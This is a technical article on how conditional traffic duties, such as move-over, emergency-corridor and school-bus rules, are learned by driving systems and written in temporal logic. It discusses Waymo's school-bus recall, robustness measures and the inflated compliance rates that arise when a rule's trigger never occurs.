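# Conditional traffic duties, formalized law and learned driving systems

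## Conditional traffic duties and learned driving systems

A conditional traffic duty is a legal duty that binds a driver only while certain facts hold. Examples are the duties to move over for a stopped fire truck, pull aside for an ambulance, open a corridor for rescue vehicles in a traffic jam and stop for a school bus. Human drivers learn these duties from a handbook and may then go months without needing them. Self-driving cars increasingly learn to drive from recorded data, which raises the questions of whether they learn such duties at all and how anyone could verify that they have.

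A car is travelling at 30 m/s (about 108 km/h, or 67 mph) in the right lane of a two-lane carriageway. A fire truck stands on the right shoulder 300 m ahead with its lights flashing. At constant speed, the car will draw level with the truck in ten seconds. All 50 US states have a move-over law for this situation (Frank, 2026, *The Move Over Rule Exists In All 50 States*). Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-861.1. Drivers to yield right-of-way or reduce speed*, in the version of November 2025, the driver must change into a lane that is not adjacent to the truck, here the left lane, if that is reasonable and with due regard for safety and traffic. If a lane change would be unreasonable or unsafe, perhaps because another car is alongside, the driver may stay in the right lane but must proceed with due caution and at a safe speed for the conditions, for which the statute gives no figure.

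The lane-change requirement applies only on highways with at least four lanes, at least two of them in the driver's direction, so the example assumes a second carriageway of the same width on the other side. A driver who neither changes lanes nor takes the permitted alternative commits reckless driving. Virginia requires drivers to do the same for a broken-down car with its hazard flashers on, but failing to do so is only a traffic infraction.

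### The four parts of a conditional duty

A conditional traffic duty has four parts. The trigger is the set of facts that starts the duty. The required conduct is what the driver must then do. An exception is a fact that cancels or changes the duty even when the trigger is present, such as a police officer waving the driver through. The release is the set of facts that ends the duty.

The table below gives the four parts of each of four duties. The rule on approaching emergency vehicles comes from *§ 46.2-829* of the Code of Virginia, as it stood in June 2026. The school-bus rule comes from *§ 46.2-859. Passing a stopped school bus* of the same code, which the state amended in 2026. The emergency corridor, or *Rettungsgasse*, is a German duty under section 11(2) of the road traffic regulations (StVO). The German Federal Ministry of Transport describes this duty in English.

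| Duty | Trigger | Required conduct | Exceptions | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move over (Virginia § 46.2-861.1) | Driver approaches a stationary vehicle with flashing blue, red or amber lights, hazard flashers, caution signs or lit flares | Change to a non-adjacent lane if reasonable; otherwise due caution and a safe speed | Highway work zones | None stated; implied once the driver is no longer approaching |
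| Yield to an approaching emergency vehicle (Virginia § 46.2-829) | Emergency vehicle approaches with siren, whistle or air horn sounding and emergency lights flashing | Drive to the nearest edge of the roadway, clear of any intersection, as quickly as conditions permit; stop and stay there | A law-enforcement officer directs otherwise | The emergency vehicle has passed |
| Emergency corridor (StVO § 11(2)) | Traffic moves at walking pace or stands still on a motorway, or on a road outside built-up areas with at least two lanes in one direction | Leave a gap between the far-left lane and the lane to its right | None in the paragraph itself | None stated |
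| Stop for a school bus (Virginia § 46.2-859) | Driver approaches, from any direction, a school bus that has stopped to take on or let off passengers | Stop and remain stopped | Bus on the other roadway of a divided highway, beyond a barrier or unpaved strip; officer or crossing guard beside a school directs the driver past | All passengers are clear of the road and the bus is in motion |

Virginia's two duties towards emergency vehicles look alike but have different triggers. Lights alone trigger the duty towards a stopped vehicle. The duty towards an approaching vehicle requires both lights and an audible signal, so an ambulance running with its lights on and its siren off does not trigger it. The required conduct also differs. A driver who pulled over and stopped beside the stopped fire truck in the example would be doing what the statute requires for an approaching vehicle.

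Slow traffic alone triggers the German duty, whether or not an emergency vehicle is approaching, so drivers must have the gap open before anyone needs it. *Damit schnelle Hilfe auch ankommt!* (2022), a leaflet from the Hessisches Ministerium des Innern und für Sport with the German wording, lists who may then use the corridor: police, fire and ambulance services, but also tow trucks and motorway maintenance vehicles. The provision does not specify when the duty ends, which matters because many drivers might assume it ends once the first ambulance has passed. Polizei Gelsenkirchen tell drivers not to close the corridor after the first emergency vehicle, since others may follow. They also advise forming it on the approach to the tail of the jam, which is earlier than the law requires.

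Courts can interpret the trigger for a duty strictly. In *Keine Verpflichtung zur Bildung einer Rettungsgasse auf autobahnähnlich ausgebauter innerörtlicher Straße* (2023), the Bavarian court BayObLG held that the duty to form an emergency corridor does not apply on a road inside a town that is built like a motorway, because extending it there would contradict the wording and go beyond permissible interpretation. This is awkward for a driving system, since two stretches of road can look the same to a camera, with the same lanes and the same jam, while the duty applies to only one of them.

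Virginia's school-bus rule applies only if the bus has stopped to take on or let off children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Sensors cannot measure that purpose, but the statute treats the use of at least one of the bus's warning devices as prima facie evidence of it, which suffices unless someone rebuts it. The definition of a school bus is entirely physical. The bus must be yellow, carry the prescribed warning devices and show the words "School Bus" in black letters at least eight inches high, front and rear. Words such as "reasonable" and "safe speed" in the move-over law are hard to formalize because they have no such physical definition.

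### Learned policies and why imitation teaches these duties poorly

In a hand-written driving program, a programmer could in principle add a line for each row of the table. A learned policy offers no obvious place for such a line. It is a driving system, usually a neural network, that maps sensor data to driving actions, and training sets the values of its many numerical parameters. The simplest way to train one is imitation learning. Developers collect a large set of recorded moments from human driving, each consisting of an observation *o* (camera images, speed, map data) and the action *a* that the driver took. They then adjust the parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy π, which amounts to minimizing the average loss

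L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i)

over all N recorded moments. This works well for whatever drivers do often and consistently, such as staying in lane or keeping a distance. Conditional duties are neither frequent nor consistent.

Because these situations are rare, they barely affect the average loss. Suppose, for illustration, that one recorded moment in 10,000 shows a stopped emergency vehicle where two-thirds of drivers change lanes, and that a policy that ignores such vehicles gives a lane change its everyday probability of 2%. In those moments, its loss is about 2 points higher than that of a policy that has learned the pattern. Averaged over the whole data set, the difference is 0.0002. Training to minimize average loss therefore gains almost nothing from learning the pattern, and small changes in ordinary lane-keeping can easily outweigh that gain.

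Human non-compliance is a harder problem because more data does not fix it. About a third of drivers ignore move-over laws, according to Frank, who cites a 2022 study of traffic-camera footage by the motoring association AAA. Austin's school district has reported thousands of illegal passes of school buses in a single school year, most of them by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. If a third of the recorded drivers stay in the right lane beside the fire truck, the policy that minimizes L(θ) exactly will also stay there with probability one third. A policy that always takes its most probable action would do better than the drivers it learned from in this case, but only because most of them comply. Some of the drivers who stay in the right lane are also obeying the law, because the left lane is occupied and they slow down instead, but the recording does not mark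 which ones.

The remaining difficulty is that the training signal does not identify the law behind a manoeuvre. A lane change to make way for a fire truck has the same label as one to overtake a slow lorry. A network may therefore learn a pattern that usually accompanies the duty, such as braking when the cars ahead brake. This works at a stopped school bus if other drivers stop first, but fails if the car arrives first or the others drive on.

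Developers can respond by training the network on more scenes that trigger the duty and by discarding recordings of drivers who broke the rule. Both remedies are sensible, but they require someone to determine for each recording whether a duty was in force and whether the driver met it. Improving imitation this way therefore requires a way to state the duty and check compliance.

### Failures on the road

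The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. In a letter of July 8, 2026 to the developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had recorded multiple cases of cars driving straight into an emergency operation or getting in the way of ambulances and fire crews. In other cases, the cars failed to detect or respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for shortfalls in a system's specification or performance, as opposed to a broken part. Morrison also rejected the usual excuse for such failures, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare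 or extreme 'edge cases.'" The agency announced meetings with developers by the end of the month and said it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not address significant safety concerns.

The letter names no company and gives no counts, so it is evidence that the failures recur, but not of how often they occur per encounter. Its point about edge cases is compatible with triggers being rare in training data. According to NHTSA, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that volume, a situation that arises once in 10,000 miles arises 200 times a week.

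The best documented case also involves Waymo's cars, and concerns school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached the right side of a school bus from a side street while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and, given the fleet's mileage, judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

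Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer notifies the agency of a recall. Waymo had designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. These features already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. Between November 5 and 17, it updated every affected car so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying put for a school bus.

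In terms of the four parts, the software recognized the trigger and began the required conduct. The car then treated the duty as over before the release, because a second duty, not to obstruct priority vehicles, had overridden it. Waymo's report does not indicate which components were learned, and the case does not prove that imitation was at fault. It does show that changing one component, the prediction of other vehicles, can cause a car to break a rule that nobody had changed.

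Violations continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 by the time of the recall, five of them after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the update, since the rollout began on November 5 and took twelve days. Later incidents are harder to attribute to an unfinished rollout. By January 23, 2026, the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, had opened its own inquiry.

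One of the incidents the NTSB is examining differed from the failure that Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of January 12. A bus was loading students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction on an undivided road, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another car. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. The Waymo system had stopped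 correctly and sent the question that determined whether it had to remain stopped, but the assistant answered it wrongly.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete. The query is not a finding that the update failed, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it has made significant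 improvements and has received no citations since March.

Human drivers in Austin pass far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, but they also drive far more miles, and neither agency has published a rate per encounter that would allow a comparison. A software fault also differs from human carelessness because every car running the software shares it. The defect in the August release put some 3,000 vehicles at risk of the same violation at once.

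Faulty recognition and faulty priorities also occur together outside school bus cases. In July 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The possible reasons it gave were that the car wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the zone.

### Writing, checking and complying

These cases raise three separate questions. One is whether anyone can write a conditional duty down exactly enough for a machine to apply it, for instance as a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". Legislatures do not write statutes with that in mind. For decades Virginia's school-bus statute lacked the word "at", so it penalized a driver who "fails to stop [...] any school bus". School Bus Fleet recounts how a judge acquitted a driver on that literal reading, after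 which the state hurriedly corrected the text. Most courts would supply the missing word, but a program would apply the text as written. It is also difficult to specify when the duty ends. Waymo's recall report uses the bus's lights and stop arm to mark that point, while Virginia requires a driver to wait until the passengers are clear and the bus is moving, so a formula written for one standard would give wrong results under the other.

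Even with a perfect formula, a program needs facts to check compliance. In Austin, the facts came from cameras on the buses, but no comparable record exists for every fire truck on every shoulder. A low count of violations is also hard to interpret without the number of encounters, because a car that never meets a school bus can't break a school-bus law. Demand for such checks is growing. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the July letter, announced that the agency had begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles that would satisfy the strict objectivity requirements of US vehicle-safety law.

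A driving system can also break a rule that is clearly written and easy to check. Waymo knew the school-bus rule, had identified a cause and owned every affected car, yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update. The remaining question is whether developers can make a learned policy comply, either by changing its training or by adding a separate component that overrules it when a duty applies.

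## Writing a conditional duty in temporal logic

To check a duty by machine, an engineer needs a record of the drive and a formula to compare it with. The record, called a trace, is a time-ordered list of moments that shows which atomic propositions, basic statements such as "the car is in the left lane", are true at each moment. Ordinary logic combines propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other moments of the trace. Engineers need these operators to express conditional duties because the required conduct usually comes after the trigger.

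### Four operators on a short trace

In the fire-truck example, let *e* stand for "a stationary vehicle with flashing lights is at the roadside, ahead of the car or level with it", and *l* for "the car is wholly in the left lane". Suppose the car holds its 30 m/s, completes a lane change by second 4 and returns to the right lane once it has passed the truck. With one sample every two seconds, and 1 for true, the trace is:

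| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *l* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Always" has the symbol G, for "globally". G *e* is true at a moment if *e* holds then and at every later moment. It is false at second 0 because *e* fails at second 12. "Eventually", F, requires a statement to hold at only one moment, now or later, so F *l* is true at second 0. "Until", U, joins two statements. *e* U *l* is true at second 0 because *l* becomes true at second 4 and *e* holds at every moment before that. "Once", O, refers to the past. O *l* is false at second 2 and true at second 12, because the car has been in the left lane by then. O can express a duty to have done something beforehand, such as stopping before crossing the line at a stop sign.

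Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the basic system with these operators, although many versions leave out the ones for the past. A survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, gives a small example of a conditional duty: G(*por* → (*sd* U *pos*)), or "whenever a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the sidewalk". Standard LTL assumes runs that never end, but recorded drives end. In the finite-trace version, LTLf, F *l* is false if the car has not changed lanes by the last sample, even though it might have changed lanes a second later.

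LTL captures the order of events but not how much time separates them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so F[0,5] *l* means that the car is in the left lane at some moment within the next five seconds.

### The move-over formula

The obvious first formula for the move-over duty, G(*e* → *l*), is too strict. It requires the car to be in the left lane whenever the truck is there. An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, as happens here at second 0, so a driver violates the formula by being in the right lane 300 m before the truck. G(*e* → F *l*) is too lenient. A car satisfies it even if it passes the truck in the right lane at full speed and moves left ten minutes later to overtake a lorry.

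A deadline removes most of that slack. The formula G(*e* → F[0,5] *l*) gives the car five seconds to move left, half the time it has before it draws level with the truck. The five-second limit is an assumption, since the statute gives no figure. A car could still move left, return to the right lane to pass the truck and then move left again within the limit, so the formula must also require it to stay in the left lane until the release. Virginia's statute only implies a release, and ¬*e* is a reasonable way to write it.

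That leaves the permitted alternative of passing at a safe speed. Let *s* stand for "the car is travelling at no more than 20 m/s", again an assumed figure (who may set such figures is a legal question in itself), and let *d* abbreviate *l* ∨ *s*, the required conduct. The formula becomes:

G( *e* → F[0,5]( *d* ∧ ( (*d* U ¬*e*) ∨ G *d* ) ) )

The formula means that whenever the truck is ahead or level, the car must within five seconds be in the left lane or at 20 m/s or less, and must keep doing one or the other until the truck is no longer ahead or level or the recording ends. The part "∨ G *d*" covers recordings that stop early. Without it, a car that had moved over properly would fail whenever the recording stopped before the truck was behind it, because "until" requires its second statement to come true at some point.

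The trace in the table satisfies the formula. The car is in the left lane at second 4, within the five-second window that starts at second 0, and it stays there until *e* becomes false at second 12. The formula holds at the later moments in the same way. A car that stays in the right lane and slows only to 22 m/s violates the formula.

The formula still has two gaps. It treats changing lanes and slowing down as equally acceptable, whereas Virginia permits slowing down only if changing lanes would be unreasonable or unsafe. It is also too lenient when the trigger comes late. If a bend hides the truck until it is 60 m away, the car passes it after two seconds and can satisfy the formula by moving left afterwards. A further clause requiring *d* whenever the car is level with the truck would close the second gap. But it would also require a driver who cannot change lanes to brake hard, from 30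 to 20 m/s within 60 m, a deceleration of about 4.2 m/s². The logic cannot determine whether "due caution" requires braking that hard.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating statutes into LTLf, contains a formula of the same shape for Virginia's duty towards an approaching emergency vehicle:

G( (φ₁ ∧ ¬*officer*) → F( φ₂ ∧ ( (φ₂ U φ₃) ∨ G φ₂ ) ) )

The trigger, φ₁, is that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren on. The required conduct, φ₂, is that the car has stopped on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane, clear of any junction. The release, φ₃, is that φ₁ no longer holds or that an officer is directing traffic. The officer condition also appears beside the trigger as an exception. The formula therefore has all four parts of the duty, but it has no deadline. The statute requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit, but a car that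 ignores the ambulance and parks at the right-hand kerb an hour later still satisfies the formula, because φ₂ and φ₃ are both true by then.

### Robustness: by how much a car complies

If the limit is 20 m/s, a true-or-false verdict is the same for a car passing the truck at 20.1 m/s as for one passing at 40. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on real-valued signals such as speed and distance, and its basic statements compare numbers, so we can also compute a robustness value. For the statement "speed is at most 20 m/s", this value is 20 minus the actual speed. A car at 22 m/s scores 20 − 22 = −2, and a car at 17 m/s scores +3. By the convention summarized in *STLCG++* (2025), a positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the trace violates it. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad,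 Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) notes that when the value is exactly zero, the smallest disturbance can change the verdict.

Larger formulas get their values from smaller ones by fixed rules. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. If the car's speed beside the truck is 24, then 22, then 21 m/s, the values of "at most 20 m/s" are −4, −2 and −1. "Always at most 20 m/s" then scores −4, and "eventually at most 20 m/s" scores −1. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists this grading of compliance among the advantages of temporal logic. A planner can use it to choose the less bad of two manoeuvres, which it could not do if both were only marked "violated".

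The move-over duty shows a weakness in the scheme. The driver must satisfy a condition on either position, measured in metres, or speed, measured in metres per second, and "or" takes the higher of the two values. Suppose the car would have to move 3 m further left to be wholly in the left lane, and is 2 m/s too fast for the alternative. The values are −3 and −2, so the result is −2 and slowing down looks like the nearer way to comply. If speed is measured in km/h instead, the same excess gives −7.2, so the result is −3 and the lane change looks nearer. The sign, and so the verdict, is correct in either unit, but the size of the number has no physical meaning.

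Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, describe this as a limitation that their own, more expressive logic inherits from STL. They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. The ranges must be chosen carefully, as *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows with the requirement that speed stay below 50 or engine speed exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute. A vehicle whose speed never exceeds 5 has an ample margin of 45. Dividing this by 50, the largest possible margin for speed, gives 0.9, but dividing it by 2,100, the largest possible margin for engine speed, gives 0.02, which suggests a near miss. For the fire truck, someone would still have to decide how many metres of lane change to treat as equivalent to one metre per second of braking, since the statute doesn't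 specify this.

Even a robustness value based only on distance can mislead. A car 3 m short of the left lane scores −3 whether that lane is empty or a lorry is alongside, though it is much closer to complying in the first case. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) therefore proposes values that rise with the probability of satisfying the statement. This is closer to what a driver wants to know, but it requires a model of how the vehicles may move next, so the score depends on the quality of the prediction.

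### From the Vienna Convention to a set of motorway rules

In the 1980s, Marek Sergot and others wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. For automated vehicles, the work that led to today's formulas began in Munich in 2015 with Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They formalized five motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind many national codes. They were concerned with liability, and argued that nobody could hold a car responsible for a collision if engineers could prove that it always satisfies the rules. They wrote the rules in higher-order logic, which can also define notions such as "the area a vehicle occupies", and used Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks mathematical proofs. Emergency vehicles appear only in a rule that exempts priority vehicles from all the other rules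 except the one against causing damage. This rule covers what an ambulance may do, but not what other drivers must do for it.

Two years later, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues turned to the German rules on overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Their first step, *codification*, puts the text of a rule into logical form. The rule that a driver moving out to overtake must not endanger anyone behind becomes G(*begin-overtaking* → *sd-rear*), where *sd-rear* means a safe distance to the vehicle behind. The second step, *concretisation*, defines those propositions in terms of positions and speeds, which they found harder. To detect overtaking, for example, they had to define four points in time, from when the car first touches the lane divider to when it is fully back in its lane. They proved in Isabelle that their lane-change detection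 matches this definition. The proof rules out programming errors in the detector, but it doesn't establish that a court would accept the definition.

In 2020 two groups moved from single rules to sets of rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, covered German dual carriageways and wrote every rule in the form G(premise → conclusion). Exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front. For instance, the ban on passing on the right applies only if the car is *not* in an acceleration lane, *not* in a diverging lane and *not* in dense traffic, with a further condition for built-up areas. The form suits conditional duties because the premise is the trigger minus the exceptions. The group used existing software to turn each formula into an automaton, which serves as the monitor. It reads the trace one step at a time and changes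 state when the rule is broken. The group also found a conflict in the German regulations, which do not specify whether the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns, is an exception to the right of way.

The other group, again in Munich, was Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, whose *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* uses MTL and draws on German regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Their method has four steps:

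1. Extract the rule from all the legal sources that bear on it.
2. Restate it precisely in plain language, including the situation in which it applies.
3. Define the functions, predicates and propositions it needs, in a form that other rules can reuse.
4. Combine them into a temporal-logic formula that matches the plain-language version.

The second step matters most for the law because it is the last one that a lawyer without training in logic can check. Everything after it depends on the engineers' translation, and there is a real risk that they get it wrong. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalize the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds.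 One of them wrote F[0,30]((*v* > 100) → G[0,20](*v* > 100)). No drive can violate that formula. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its first half is false, and F ("eventually") requires only one such moment. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, the implication is true at the start. The formula should have used "and" instead of "if … then".

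The Munich rules are still in use. *SanDRA* (2025) converts them from MTL to LTLf to verify driving decisions proposed by a large language model, on the grounds that traffic rules placed in the model's prompt can be read in more than one way. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues want the approach to become general practice. They argue that traffic rules should be stated explicitly in one central place, whereas developers typically leave them implicit and scattered across a vehicle's software.

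### The emergency-corridor rule in detail

One of the rules that Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized is the German emergency-corridor duty, which they label R_I4. With shortened names, the formula is:

```
G( congestion ∨ slow_traffic →
     ( wide_enough → ¬on_shoulder
                     ∧ (leftmost_lane → drives_leftmost ∧ single_lane)
                     ∧ (¬leftmost_lane → drives_rightmost) )
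   ∧ ( ¬wide_enough → drives_rightmost ∧ rightmost_lane ∧ single_lane ) )
```

The first line is the trigger. If the road is wide enough for a corridor, cars must stay off the shoulder, those in the leftmost lane must keep to its left edge without straddling two lanes, and all others must keep right. If it is too narrow, everyone moves into the rightmost lane, which may be the shoulder. Most of the legal content is in the definitions of these terms:

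| Predicate | True if | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| congestion | at least 3 vehicles ahead in the same lane are at or below the threshold speed | 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) |
| slow_traffic | as for congestion | 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) |
| wide_enough | the road's lanes together reach the threshold width | 7.0 m |
| drives_leftmost | the car is within the threshold distance of the left lane boundary, or of a vehicle to its left | 0.1 m (boundary), 0.75 m (vehicle) |

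Both speed tests require three vehicles, so traffic that meets the congestion test always meets the slow-traffic test. Removing "congestion" from the formula would therefore change no verdict, and the effective trigger is 8.33 m/s. German law sets the trigger at walking pace or standstill. People walk at about 1.4 m/s, so the formula's trigger is roughly six times the legal one, and even the lower congestion threshold is twice walking pace.

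A car that follows the formula will open the corridor early, which does no harm and resembles the Gelsenkirchen police's advice to form it on the approach to the jam. But if the formula were used to test whether drivers obeyed the law, it would wrongly classify people driving at 25 km/h in the middle of their lane as violators. The higher threshold would better suit Austria, where drivers must keep the corridor clear as soon as a jam starts to form, according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Emergency lane*.

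The trigger is also too narrow. It requires three slow vehicles ahead in the same lane, which the first three cars in each lane of a standing queue do not have. When an accident blocks the road, these cars are the closest to it, where the ambulance has to get through, but the formula places no duty on them unless the crashed vehicles bring the count to three.

The 7 m width equals two lanes of 3.5 m. As defined, the sum includes a hard shoulder if the map records one as a lane. A narrow carriageway can therefore pass the test because of a strip that the rule then forbids cars to use.

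R_I4 also gives drivers no time to comply. Apart from "always", it contains no temporal operator, so it applies to each moment separately. As soon as the third vehicle ahead slows to 8.33 m/s, a car in the left lane must already be within 10 cm of the lane boundary. By contrast, the same authors' rule on following distance gives a driver three seconds to restore a safe gap after another vehicle cuts in. It uses "once" to check whether a cut-in began within the last three seconds. A similar clause would have made R_I4 easier to obey.

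### What the recorded drivers did

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues ran their monitor on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds. These are the shares of vehicles that complied:

| Rule | Share complying |
|---|---|
| Safe distance to vehicles ahead | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
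| Not driving faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Not impeding traffic flow | 99.79% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| No reversing or U-turns | 100% |
| Emergency corridor (R_I4) | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

Nearly two-thirds of drivers broke at least one rule within a few seconds, which reflects the formulas as well as the driving. With the parameters in the paper, a car at 30 m/s behind another at the same speed needs a gap of only about 11 m, which few would call strict. But a car at 35 m/s closing on a lorry at 25 m/s needs about 42 m, and a driver about to pull out and overtake may well get closer than that. Drivers also had no reason to know that their driving would be checked against a formula to the metre.

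The perfect score for the emergency corridor rule, R_I4, needs the most careful interpretation because no jam occurred in the recordings. The rule's trigger was never true, so no driver could break it. The paper acknowledges this and concludes only that the formula raises no false alarms in free-flowing traffic. However, it leaves another rule, about making room for vehicles joining from an access ramp, out of the same evaluation because the scenarios had no access ramps. By that standard, R_I4 should have been left out too.

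The rule against stopping also scored 100%, but this score reflects actual compliance by every driver. The rule applies whenever there is no jam and no vehicle standing ahead, which was the case throughout the recordings.

### Vacuous compliance

R_I4's score is an example of vacuous compliance, which means satisfying a conditional rule only because its trigger never occurred. This can happen because an "if … then" statement is true by definition whenever its "if" part is false, whether or not its "then" part is true. Engineers encountered the problem in hardware and software verification long before they applied verification to cars. Dokhanchi and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer every request, G(*request* → F *answer*). If a modelling error prevents requests from ever arising, the system passes the check even if it cannot answer anything.

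When a duty rarely applies, counting every trip that satisfies the formula can greatly inflate the compliance rate. Suppose a test fleet makes 10,000 trips, 20 of them pass a stopped emergency vehicle, and the car fails to move over or slow down on 12 of those 20. The formula holds on 9,988 trips, a compliance rate of 99.88%, but the car complied on only 8 of the 20 trips where the duty applied, or 40%. Across all trips, a car that never complied would still score 99.80%, only a fifth of a percentage point below a perfect score. The 40% is the figure to report, though with only 20 encounters its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%.

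Robustness values do not solve this problem and can make it worse. The formula *trigger* → *conduct* is equivalent to ¬*trigger* ∨ *conduct*, so its value is the higher of the values of ¬*trigger* and *conduct*. For example, a simplified corridor rule might have as its trigger that the vehicle ahead is moving at 8.33 m/s or less. In traffic flowing at 30 m/s, the negated trigger has a value of 30 − 8.33 = 21.67, so the rule scores at least that much wherever the car is in its lane. In a standing jam, a car in the left lane that is ideally placed, 5 cm from the boundary, scores 0.05. An average over many trips would therefore mostly measure traffic speed.

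The remedy is to count only the time or the encounters in which the premise was true. Esterle and colleagues did this for their rules, using recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. One rule requires a safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes, and its premise is true only for an instant in each lane change. Violations were a negligible share of total driving time, but when only the time when the premise held was counted, roughly one lane change in four was a violation in both countries. They add that a violation rate close to 100% would probably point to an error in the formalization.

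A partly vacuous compliance rate is harder to spot than a perfect score. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a 2022 sequel by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, uses the operator "once" to write the German stop-sign rule. Whenever a car crosses the line, it must at some earlier time have stood still in front of it for three seconds. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never passed the stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been lower. If one vehicle in five passed it, for example, 90% overall would mean that half of those failed. The paper does not give the share. It attributes the violations to drivers who rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just beyond it. The three-second wait is also a parameter the researchers chose, so a driver who stopped fully for two seconds would count as a violator.

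Recorded and simulated traffic may lack certain situations, leaving no encounters to count, so the authors also built scenarios by hand for every rule in their set. In one of them a car runs a red light, which shows that the formula can detect a violation. R_I4 has no such result in the 2020 evaluation, and testing the corridor rule would first require creating a traffic jam.

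## Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

Under Virginia's move-over law, slowing down is an exception to the duty to change lanes, but the move-over formula ignores this. A formula of the shape "if trigger, then conduct" has no place for an exception. It also does not specify what a car should do when two duties require opposite things, or after it has already broken a rule.

### Exceptions as negated conditions

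The usual remedy, which Esterle and colleagues applied to German dual carriageways, is to negate the exception beside the trigger:

G( (*trigger* ∧ ¬*exception*) → *conduct* )

The exception can also go on the right side of the arrow, G( *trigger* → (*conduct* ∨ *exception*) ), and the same traces satisfy both versions. The second version is more useful in practice because a monitor can report which half of the "or" was true, which separates drivers who complied from drivers who had an excuse.

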